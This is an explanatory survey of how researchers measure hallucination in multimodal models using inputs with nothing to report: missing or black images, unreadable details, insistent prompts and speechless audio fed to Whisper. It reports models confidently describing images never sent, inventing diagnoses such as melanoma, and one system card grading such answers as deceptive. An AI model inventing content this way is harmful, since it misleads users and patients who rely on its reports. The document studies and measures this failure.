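# Measuring hallucination in multimodal language models: false positives on inputs that contain nothing to act on

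## Hallucination, false positives and inputs with nothing to report

A multimodal language model takes in images, audio or video as well as text. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design for images, in which a vision encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers and a learned projection maps those lists into the space where the language model represents words. In the paper's experiments, the picture comes before the user's question as a series of extra tokens (the units in which the model handles text), and the model then writes its answer. Some multimodal models also produce pictures or sound, but only text outputs matter here, such as descriptions, transcripts, alerts and proposed tasks.

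Hallucination in a multimodal language model roughly means output that the input does not support. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any claim in the output that the input contradicts or fails to support. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) instead defines it as any inconsistency with the input or with established world knowledge. If a caption dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889, it is a hallucination under the first definition, because the photograph does not show the date, but not under the second, because the date contradicts neither the photograph nor world knowledge.

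Applying any of these definitions to a long answer takes a lot of work. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 split each text into atomic claims, statements small enough to check one at a time. Image descriptions averaged 4.2 claims and video descriptions 5.6. Three annotators then reviewed each sample independently, and the team discarded the samples on which they did not all agree, about 24% of the total. GPT-4.1's lists were also incomplete, covering on average 92% of the reference claims that people had written for 300 samples.

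A negative input, which is a test input that contains nothing of the kind asked for, avoids most of this. The right output is silence, an empty answer or a statement that nothing is there. Any content the model reports on a negative input is a false positive, which some papers call a false alarm. A positive input contains something the model should report or act on.

Speech recognition has the simplest case, because if nobody speaks in a recording, the correct transcript is empty and any text is invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) uses speechless recordings to remove doubt about which words from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, are hallucinations. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) measures the share of all clips that have a non-empty transcript. The insertion error rate, a common measure for ordinary speech, doesn't work here because it divides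 by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero.

Some judgement is still needed, but mostly at an earlier stage, when somebody has to make sure that the input really is negative. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), on software that detects camera tampering, counts a clip as negative only if the condition occurred nowhere in the whole recording, and does not accept the lack of an alert from the detector as evidence of that. For *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) needed ordinary videos in which nothing called for a safety warning. They screened 315 candidates and kept 259, dropping any clip with even a marginal hint of danger, because one mislabelled clip would raise the false-positive rate of every model that warned about it.

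Grading the output can also require a person or a judge model (a language model that grades outputs), because a chat model seldom returns an empty string. The grader has to recognise a reply such as "I don't see an image" as correct.

### Four kinds of negative input

Negative inputs differ in how much they contain. At one extreme the input is absent, as when a user asks for an opinion on a photograph of a skin lesion that failed to upload. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call a confident description of a missing picture a mirage. They reserve the word hallucination for cases where the model did receive a picture and adds or alters details in it. Under the definition that Yang and colleagues use, both count as hallucination, because the input supports neither. That usage is more convenient for counting false positives across many kinds of test.

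An input can also be present but contain only blank content or noise. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ask a question about a real image, then repeat it with an all-black image in every image slot. Because the black image is a valid file, a simple check for missing attachments would not catch the problem. The audio counterpart is room tone, the faint background sound of a room where nobody is talking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) treats the empty string as the only correct transcript of room tone.

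Other inputs have plenty of content, but none of it is relevant to the task. In *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), models receive sequences of screenshots from a phone or computer and must predict which tasks the user will want done next. In some sequences the user only scrolls and browses without a goal, so the correct list of tasks is empty.

The last kind is the near miss, which closely resembles a real signal but isn't one. In an example from *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a user tells a video assistant to speak up when the water boils, but the pot only simmers. *InteractionBench* also looks for near misses in videos where the awaited event happens at another moment. For still images, *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the near miss in the question. For example, the picture shows a cat and a door frame, and the model has to say whether it can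 see a cat and a pillar.

A good score on near misses shows more about a model than a good score on absent or blank images. A developer could get a perfect score on absent and blank images with a few lines of code that check for a file and measure its brightness, and the model behind that code might still report that water is boiling as soon as steam appears. Near misses test whether the model can tell that the condition in the instruction has been met, which is harder than recognizing that the scene roughly matches it.

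The negative inputs that reveal most about a model are also the hardest to label as having nothing to report. Besides black images, Ahmed and colleagues pair questions with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. In an audit of their data, two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 items with a wrong image, compared with 13 of 140 with a black image.

### What makes an input actionable

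Whether an input is actionable, meaning that it calls for a response, depends on the task and the user as well as the input. For example, a ten-second clip of piano music gives a speech transcription program nothing to transcribe, but a program that names tunes can use it.

One task in *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, requires the agent to stay silent until it hears a sound that the user has named beforehand, such as an alarm. An alarm is therefore a positive input only if the user gave that instruction, and is otherwise background noise. Chai and colleagues attach three different user profiles to every screen recording. If the recording shows a session of looking at housing, the right suggestion for a wealthy user is to buy an expensive property, while for a student it is to find a cheap rental. A profile can even rule out every task, so that the correct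 answer for the same recording is an empty list.

Whether an offer is a false positive also depends on time and place. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who orders coffee at home every morning. Offering to place the order makes sense at 8 a.m. in the kitchen but is a false positive during the evening commute, even though the routine is just as much a part of the user's history then.

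Hospitals make a similar distinction for bedside monitor alarms. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that, under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. Fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care meet that definition. The rest are not necessarily measurement errors. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* describes a nonactionable alarm as one that correctly identifies the patient's condition but requires no intervention, such as an alarm for a brief dip in blood oxygen.

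An assistant can produce a false positive without making a false statement, by reading every word on the screen correctly and still proposing something that nobody wants. *HALO* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that offer help unasked, adds that correctly detecting a real need does not by itself make it acceptable to step in.

This flexibility makes the ground truth less certain. Chai and colleagues had three people list the tasks they could infer from each recording and kept those that at least two had named. An empty list therefore means that no two annotators named the same task. That is reasonable evidence that there was nothing to do, but weaker than the evidence that a silent recording contains no words.

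### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a test contains 20 positive inputs and 80 negative ones. The model responds to 18 of the positive inputs, and also to 12 of the negative ones. Every input falls into one of four cells:

| | Model responds | Model stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive input | 18 hits | 2 misses | 20 |
| Negative input | 12 false positives | 68 correct silences | 80 |
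| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Four standard measures come out of this table:

- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real signals that the model reports: 18 / 20 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of the model's reports that are right: 18 / 30 = 60%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of negative inputs on which the model produces at least one false positive: 12 / 80 = 15%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / 1.50 = 72%. A harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of its two numbers than an ordinary average would (here the average is 75%).

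Recall uses only the top row of the table and the false-positive rate only the row below it. Precision uses both, since its denominator adds hits from positive inputs to false positives from negative ones. If half of the negative inputs are removed at random, the same model produces about 6 false positives on the remaining 40. The false-positive rate is still 15%, but precision rises to 18 / 24, or 75%, and F1 to 82%. Precision figures from test sets with different proportions of positive and negative inputs are therefore not directly comparable.

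The false-positive rate also has a weakness, since it depends heavily on which negative inputs the tester chose. If the tester adds 1,000 black images to the original test and the model correctly stays silent on all of them, the rate drops from 15% to 12 / 1,080, or about 1.1%. F1 stays at 2 × 18 / (2 × 18 + 12 + 2) because its formula doesn't include correct silences.

The table also simplifies by giving each input a single response, whereas a model might invent three tasks from one idle screen recording. If it did so on all 12 of the negative inputs where it responded, it would produce 36 false positives, or 0.45 per negative input, but the false-positive rate would still be 15%. A model can also add an invented event to its report of a real one, which a rate calculated only from negative inputs doesn't count.

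The table also has no cell for a response that gets the content of a positive input wrong. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this error from hallucination. It classes a response as a hallucination if the model names an object when the right answer is "none" or "nobody", and as merely incorrect if there was something to name and the model named the wrong thing.

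### Why a test needs both kinds of input

A model that responds to every input in the test above has a recall of 20 out of 20, but its false-positive rate is 100% and its precision is 20%, the share of positive inputs in the test. *Evaluation* (2020) derives this as a general property of any rule that always answers "positive". A model that never responds has no false positives on the 80 negative inputs and a recall of zero. Its accuracy, the share of all inputs handled correctly, is still 80%, not far below the 86% of the model in the table.

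A model that always reports something and a model that never does are both useless, but a test with only one kind of input would give one of them full marks. For a long time, many tests of image understanding consisted almost entirely of inputs with something to report. Lovenia and colleagues found that "none" or a similar answer was correct for only about 0.4% of the questions in existing visual question-answering data, so a model that always named an object would lose almost no marks. Song and colleagues compared their own benchmark for video assistants with ten others. Only one of the ten, by Zhao and colleagues, included whole videos in which the assistant should stay silent throughout, and none included near misses.

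A test with both kinds of input also needs a score that combines them well. Zhang and colleagues use a test set of 315 situations in which a phone assistant may offer a suggestion, and it should do so in 215 of them. A rule that always offers one has an F1 of 81.1% on this set, but 33% on the 20 positive and 80 negative inputs above. Song and colleagues checked their own combined score against similar scripted policies. A policy that always speaks gets 0 out of 100, and one that never speaks gets 6.5, which is the percentage of their 1,060 test items (69 of them) where silence is correct.

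Another safeguard is to pair negative cases with positive ones. Xiao and colleagues match every negative question with a positive one about the same picture and give credit only if the model answers both correctly, so a model that always says "no" scores zero. Ahmed and colleagues show each question with its real image as well as with the black and wrong ones, and count how often a model declines to answer even though the real image contains the evidence it needs, an error they call false abstention. Real models fall between always responding and never responding. A model can move along that range just by changing its threshold, the strength of evidence at which it responds, without getting any better at telling whether there is something to report.

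## Inventing an input: missing, blank and noise-filled images

Early tests for invented visual content kept the picture and used questions about something it did not show. Two of them, POPE (Li, Du and colleagues) and NOPE (Lovenia and colleagues), were published in 2023. POPE, which consists of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in an ordinary photograph, is still in use but no longer separates models very well. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) put 600 POPE questions to each of nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and all nine scored between 79.5% and 88.5%. The same models differed far more when Hong and Quan replaced the pictures in another set of 1,000 questions with black rectangles. One model invented an answer 1.1% of the time, and another 99.4%.

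### Questions about a picture that nobody sent

The simplest negative input for a vision model is a question about an image that isn't there, as when a user forgets to attach an X-ray and asks about it anyway. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues at Stanford built a test from such questions, called Phantom-0. It has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and car licence plates. The model gets only the text of the question, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no hint that the image is missing. If a question could be read as one about general knowledge, such as the phase of the moon, the team added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image.

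The mirage rate is the share of questions that a model answers as if it could see the picture, with no sign of doubt. It averaged more than 60% across the categories for the models in the study, which included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and said a crowd contained exactly 98 people. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

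Small changes to the prompt made the rate much higher. Developers who test vision models often add an instruction such as "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With that instruction, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The team also noticed fewer mirages in the companies' chat apps than in their APIs, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message raised the apps to a similar rate.

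The mirage rate only approximates a false-positive rate, because of how answers were graded. GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, and every other answer counted as a mirage. The rate therefore excludes hedged descriptions that invent a finding, such as "this may be a hairline fracture". It would also include answers that describe nothing, such as an empty reply or a refusal to diagnose on safety grounds.

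Asadi and colleagues also tested missing medical images. They asked Gemini 3 Pro for a description and a final diagnosis from a skin photograph, an ECG, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, without attaching any of them. They repeated each request with 200 random seeds (numbers that set the model's random choices) to get a distribution of diagnoses. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them. Common diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

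The paper describes this as a bias towards disease, but whether it is one depends on what the model's answers are compared with. People tend to photograph a mole because it worries them, and pathologists mostly receive tissue that a doctor already suspects. A model that reproduced the usual mix of diagnoses for such pictures would also name diseases more often than not. The test covers only one model and used a prompt stating that there was one attachment. A diagnosis of melanoma after a failed upload is still a serious false positive, whichever comparison is right.

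### Benchmark accuracy without the picture

The same study reports a "mirage score", which is easy to confuse with the mirage rate but measures something else:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, without seeing any images. That is 47.9%, compared with 76.0% with them, so the mirage score is 63%. Across six benchmarks, the four models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

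A model can get a high mirage score without producing any mirages. Most of the prompts in this experiment required the model to select exactly one option, which didn't allow it to say that the image was missing. Lucky guesses also raise the score. On yes/no questions, random guessing is right about half the time, so a model that gets 75% with images would have a mirage score of about 67% if it guessed without them.

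The strongest evidence that the mirage score mostly measures the benchmark comes from a text-only model. The team trained this small model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from ReXVQA with the images removed. On the held-out test it beat every frontier model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can only have used the wording of the questions and the patterns in the answers. Any model that picks up those patterns will have a high mirage score on ReXVQA, whether or not it would describe a missing X-ray to a patient.

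One of the paper's claims doesn't quite match its own numbers. It reports that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the extra accuracy that images added. But in a later experiment, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) without images on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. Its accuracy with images was 68.8%, so the images added about 37 points, more than the model scored without them.

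In that later experiment, Asadi and colleagues tried to repair the benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter probably caused the below-chance score, because it deletes questions whose wording points to the right answer and keeps those whose wording is misleading. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned benchmarks only to compare the models used in the filtering.

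GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing than when the image was removed without notice. The team added an instruction saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, and in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro. Since the model had the same information about the question in both cases, the team infers that it has two ways of operating, and that it makes less use of hidden patterns when it has been told to guess. This is possible, but the evidence comes from one model, and the added instruction also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differ in more than whether the model was told about the missing image. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the picture. Whatever caused the drop in accuracy, it means that this check will miss some of those questions.

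### Is a mirage a different kind of error?

Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage differs in kind from a hallucination. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. A hallucination adds unsupported details within a valid frame. There really is a picture to describe or an essay to write, and the model makes up an object or a citation.
2. In a mirage the frame itself is false. The model constructs a picture that the user never provided and bases the rest of the conversation on it.
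3. A hallucination normally involves something false or inconsistent, while a mirage can lead to an answer that is correct in every respect.
4. Models answer more accurately in the middle of a mirage than when they know they are guessing, which suggests a separate process.

The weakest claim is that the model constructs the false frame. Every question in Phantom-0 presupposes a picture. Somebody who writes "Please interpret this chest X-ray" has already asserted that there is an X-ray, and the model wrongly accepts this. Language models make the same mistake with text alone when they explain the causes of an event that never happened. The study's results fit this reading, since the mirage rate rose when the prompt asserted more firmly that there was an image. There would be better evidence that the model constructs the frame if it described a picture after a message that didn't mention one,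 but Phantom-0 has no questions of that kind.

Correctness doesn't separate the two errors either, because Yang and colleagues count an unsupported claim about a real photograph as a hallucination even if it happens to be true. The claim of a separate process rests on the single comparison with GPT-5.1.

Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for such a process inside the models and propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the wording of the question without using visual information. In the other, which they call a spurious image, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there. Only the spurious image resembles the false frame in the Stanford argument.

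They asked the model each question with the image attached, then again without it. If the model gave the same answer in nearly the same words both times, they labeled the original answer mirage-like. If it instead objected that the image was missing, they labeled the original answer non-mirage-like. They then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. Some rephrasings changed the label, which produced pairs with the same picture, almost the same question and opposite labels. Finally, they trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict the labels.

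On VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about radiology images, probes that used the difference between the two members of a pair were right 97% of the time for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 96% for the much larger Qwen3-32B-VL. On MedXpertQA, whose long expert questions contain more textual clues, the figures were 71% and 76%. Simple linear probes that saw one answer at a time were right 57% to 75% of the time across the benchmarks. The gap between the benchmarks suggested two kinds of mirage, but Ben-Levi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and leave the causal test to future work. The label is also only a proxy, because a model may look at the picture, find that it agrees with the text, and give the same answer it gives without the picture. If the hypothesis is right, removing textual clues from training data and benchmarks would not affect the spurious images.

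So far, a mirage looks like a hallucination on an absent input, and the case for a difference in kind is weak. A blank image is a more direct test because the user correctly assumes there is a picture, even though it shows nothing.

### Black, noisy and unrelated pictures

If models invented content only because they accepted a false claim about an attachment, then a real but empty attachment should stop most of it. For many models it doesn't. Hong and Quan took 1,000 questions from existing tests of object presence, spatial relations, counting and reasoning, and replaced the original image in three ways:

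- A completely black image of the same size.
- Gaussian noise, which gives every pixel a random brightness around mid-grey, like the static on an old television.
- A real photograph that contains none of the objects in the question.

A judge model decided whether each answer invented something, and a manual check of 200 samples found it right about 95% of the time. These are the results, in per cent:

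| Model | Invention on black | Invention on noise | Invention on unrelated photo | Accuracy with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 14.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7 | 2.6 | 12.2 | 75.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2 | 17.6 | 37.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8 | 57.8 | 37.8 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8 | 67.9 | 15.1 | 72.1 |
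| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6 | 57.5 | 32.1 | 69.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0 | 52.3 | 54.2 | 66.9 |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4 | 79.1 | 37.1 | 71.3 |

The column for unrelated photographs uses a narrower definition, counting only answers that assert an object the question implies but the photograph lacks. Its lower numbers therefore don't mean that unrelated photographs are easier. Even with this definition, they are clearly harder for the two Qwen3 models, which almost always recognise an empty picture but go wrong on 12% to 14% of the questions paired with an unrelated photograph.

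A model can invent answers at very different rates for black images and for noise. Qwen2.5-VL-72B invented answers for 40% of the black images but only 9% of the noisy ones, while a smaller model in the same family did worse on noise. Testing with black images alone could therefore mislead a developer about how often a model invents answers. Accuracy on real images is also a poor predictor, since Molmo2-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have nearly the same accuracy but invent answers for black images at very different rates.

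Larger models don't reliably do better. Hong and Quan also ran the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and its rate on black images was 76.4%, compared with 45.8% for the 11-billion version. The big improvement came between generations, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Hong and Quan suspect that the later stages of Qwen3's training account for it, but they can't separate this from the other changes between the two generations with their data.

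Some of these false positives are debatable. Of the 1,000 questions, 350 ask whether an object is present, and a bare "no" is correct when the image is a black rectangle. Hong and Quan also acknowledge that some questions can reasonably be answered from general knowledge, though their method counts such answers as invention.

The models register that the picture is blank. A linear probe on the internal activations told black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model. This is weak evidence, because measuring the brightness would work just as well, and a model does not necessarily use a signal that a probe can read. The paper therefore adds two measurements of behaviour: how much more probability the model assigns to sentences such as "The image is completely black" when the image is in fact black, and how much the change of image shifts the model's predictions for the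 words of its answer. In 28.1% of the 9,000 combinations of model and question, both measurements passed their thresholds and the model still committed to an invented answer, so a failure to detect the blank image is not a good explanation for those cases. In another 47.8%, both passed and the model declined to answer.

An earlier version of the paper reported much worse results because of a scoring error. It counted an answer as an invention if the model assigned that answer a higher probability than a stock refusal. But a model nearly always assigns a higher probability to its own words, even when they are a refusal, so the rule counted 4,299 refusals as inventions.

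The same error probably spoiled an attempt to reduce invention. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of answers, with the answer to the real image marked as preferred and the answer to the blank image as rejected. After training, the model's rate of invention on black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. But they had picked the pairs with the faulty rule. In the main test, about two-thirds of the model's answers flagged by this rule were refusals, so the training may well have taught it not to refuse.

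Neither this study nor the Stanford one ran the same models on both missing and black images, so neither shows how much the false claim of an attachment contributes by itself. The results with black images do show that models can invent image content without that claim.

### Unreadable targets and insistent prompts

The images in Ghost-100 are full of content, and only the detail the user asks about is unavailable. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 synthetic images, including name badges with blurred or meaningless text and clocks with no readable time. They asked about each image in five increasingly insistent ways. The mildest prompt is "Is the name clearly visible in this image? Answer Yes or No." The next asks the model to attempt a transcription, and the harshest demands the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

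People judged which answers from three small open models contained an invention. For all three, the rate jumped from the first prompt level, the mildest, to the second. It later fell between the second and third levels for Qwen3-VL-8B, the third and fourth for Qwen2-VL-7B, and the fourth and fifth for MiniCPM-V 2.6.

A larger version, *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), followed in the same year. It used 800 images, the same five levels and nine open models, which makes 4,000 answers per model. The 200 new images show scenes that strongly suggest an object which isn't there, such as a speaker at a podium without a microphone. Fixed rules determine whether an answer is an invention. GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't see the image, separately rates the answer's severity from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an elaborate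 invention with several made-up details).

Most models invented more under pressure. From the mildest prompt to the harshest, the rate rose from 23% to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 21% to 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B. DeepSeek-VL-7B did worst, going from 39% to 64%. InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14% and 15% at every level. Gemma-4-E4B started at 1.5%, peaked at 13.5% in the middle and fell to almost zero under the harshest prompt. (The paper's averages over the five levels are less reliable, since its text and its table give different values for some models.)

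Average severity tended to rise with the rate, from 2.39 to 2.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 2.01 to 2.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B. For InternVL2.5-8B, the two measures contradict each other. A severity of 3 or more is supposed to mean the answer is invented. If 14% of the answers had scored at least 3, the average would have been at least 1.28, but it was between 1.01 and 1.24. The rules and the judge model must therefore have disagreed about many of this model's answers.

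The prompt levels differ in more than tone, although Jiang and colleagues treat tone as the only difference. The mildest prompt for badges and clocks is a yes/no question about visibility, while the others ask for a transcription. A model can avoid inventing a name at the first level by answering "no", so the rise in false positives at the second level may have little to do with tone. In the questions about absent objects, the two strongest prompts tell the model to mark the object as present if it isn't sure. That is an instruction to lower its threshold, so the extra false positives are what the user asked for. The stronger transcription prompts give the cleanest evidence about tone because the task stays the same.

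Both papers suggest that harsh prompts sometimes reduce invention because they trigger the model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse hostile requests. One printed answer supports this. Given the harshest prompt about an unreadable badge, the model replied that it shouldn't disclose the name for privacy reasons. That reply doesn't count as an invention, but it still implies that the badge has a name on it, so a lower invention rate is not always an improvement.

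An automated check found that 717 of the 800 images strictly met the design criteria. The published rates include the other 83, so a few of the responses counted as inventions may be correct readings of mislabelled images.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish some tests of missing inputs in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety testing. The clearest is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured the share of answers that a grader classed as deceptive. The share was 87% for the older reasoning model o3 and 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

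According to the card, OpenAI also trained the model for this by deleting important content, including images, from users' requests and rewarding the model when it responded that it couldn't do the task. The CharXiv test is therefore close to the training. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that have no proper answer, the rate at which the model correctly abstained rose much less, from 44% to 53%.

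GPT-5 was also in the Stanford study, where the average mirage rate was above 60%. The two results are hard to reconcile exactly because the questions, graders and model settings all differ. The gap may be partly because the Stanford team also ran GPT models with reasoning switched off. It seems safe to conclude that training on missing inputs can greatly reduce invention, and that a low rate on one set of questions doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

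Anthropic also tests inputs other than images. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a test of "input hallucination" where some of the context is missing. Mythos Preview scored 93.8%, up from 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier model. If the score is the share of cases the model handled correctly, failures fell from about 19% to 6%. On a related test, where the model lacks a tool the task requires, the best score rose from 61.8% to 84.8%.

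The cards from September 2026 report similar results but cover images less. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on deceiving users has no missing-image test. The nearest equivalent is a task that needs a web search when the search tool isn't working. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention the problem.

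Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely to hallucinate inputs than previous models. The finding comes from an audit in which one AI model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a judge model scores the results on several dozen dimensions. The judge scores nearly every session on every dimension, including sessions where a missing input could hardly come up. Anthropic therefore uses the scores mainly to compare models, and a hospital couldn't use them to estimate how often Mythos 5.1 would describe an X-ray it never received.

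## Inventing words: audio that contains no speech

A speech recogniser gets no question about the recording, so a misleading question can't explain the text it invents, as it might when a user asks a model about a missing image. Most research on recordings without speech uses Whisper, the speech-to-text model that OpenAI introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). Whisper is no longer the most accurate open model, but it is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, by Husein Zolkepli of the Malaysian company Scicom, reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of Whisper large-v3 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared with 568,000 for the nearest open rival.

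### Why Whisper writes over noise

Whisper has an encoder, which turns up to 30 seconds of audio into a series of vectors, and a decoder, which writes the transcript one token at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the probability of each token as:

P(next token | tokens written so far, encoded audio, prompt tokens)

The prompt tokens specify settings such as the language and the task. Without the encoded audio, the decoder would be an ordinary language model, predicting each word from the words before it. When someone speaks, the audio makes one continuation much more likely than the rest. The hum of a fan does little to narrow the options, so the decoder tends to write whatever was common in its training data. To return an empty transcript, it has to predict the end-of-text token immediately.

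Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, and *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) notes that the transcripts were not guaranteed to be accurate. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) points out that stretches of silence, noise or music may have been paired with arbitrary text, which would teach the model to associate such sounds with fluent sentences.

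OpenAI's software for running Whisper includes a filter. It discards a segment only if the probability of a special no-speech token is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1, which indicates low confidence in the text. According to Aparin and colleagues, invented text often passes the filter because the model assigns it a high probability and the no-speech token a low one.

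Some evidence suggests that the decoder is the main cause of the invented text. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, in *Calm-Whisper*, ran Whisper large-v3 and a different type of recogniser, Conformer-CTC, on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city sounds. A CTC model labels each short slice of audio with a piece of text or a blank, and doesn't compose sentences freely. Conformer-CTC produced text for 13.5% of the clips, compared with 99.97% for Whisper. The two models also had different training data, so the decoder may not account for the whole gap. The encoder seems to matter as well. Aparin and colleagues could partly predict from the encoder's activations alone which clips would get past Whisper's filter.

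### Why word error rate doesn't work

The standard measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Word error rate can't distinguish a correct transcript from an invented one when a recording contains no speech, because it divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken. If somebody says "turn the lights off" and the transcript is "turn lights off please", there is one deletion and one insertion in four words, so the word error rate is 50%. If the recording contains only rain and the transcript is "thanks for watching", there are three insertions and no spoken words, which gives 3/0. A correct, empty transcript gives 0/0, which is also undefined.

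Adding up the errors over a whole test set avoids the division by zero, but the result depends on how much speech the set contains. Three invented words would raise the error rate a lot if the set contained ten seconds of audiobooks, but hardly at all if it contained ten hours.

Wang and colleagues therefore count clips instead of words. Their hallucination rate is the share of clips with a non-empty transcript, which is the false-positive rate when none of the clips contain speech. A single invented word counts as much as a long paragraph. Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the UrbanSound8K clips as "so", and only 8.5% of its invented transcripts were longer than five tokens.

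Researchers also disagree about what counts as output. *Calm-Whisper* counts any text at all and reports a rate of 99.97% for Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K. For the same model and dataset, Aparin and colleagues report about 96%, counting clips that Whisper's two-part filter would let through, without looking at the text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, report 76%, counting only text that remains after filtering. Their figure is probably lower because their procedure rejects a clip on the no-speech probability alone.

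### Which sounds draw text, and which text

The largest test is in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, by Barański, Jasiński and colleagues. They collected 301,317 files, mostly from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, and removed everything whose labels suggested speech, singing or other human voices. They also removed all music, because the labels didn't reliably separate songs from instrumental pieces, and added 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise. Whisper large-v3 wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the files.

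The kind of sound made only a moderate difference. In a separate set of 10-second AudioSet clips, the rate ranged from 31% for background and environmental sounds to 49% for sounds with an ambiguous source. Animal sounds led to more looping, where the model keeps repeating the same fragment.

Duration seemed to matter more. The team cut or repeated 200 files to fixed lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the 10-second versions, 27% of the 20-second versions and 62% of the 30-second versions. The text usually changed with the length, so the same sound doesn't reliably produce the same text. The 12% isn't a safe estimate for other 10-second recordings, because the AudioSet clips were also 10 seconds long and Whisper wrote text for them much more often.

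Whisper's inventions were repetitive. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of them and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%, and the ten most common outputs accounted for more than half. Some, such as "subtitles by the amara org community", were clearly left over from online video, and a few were obscene threats.

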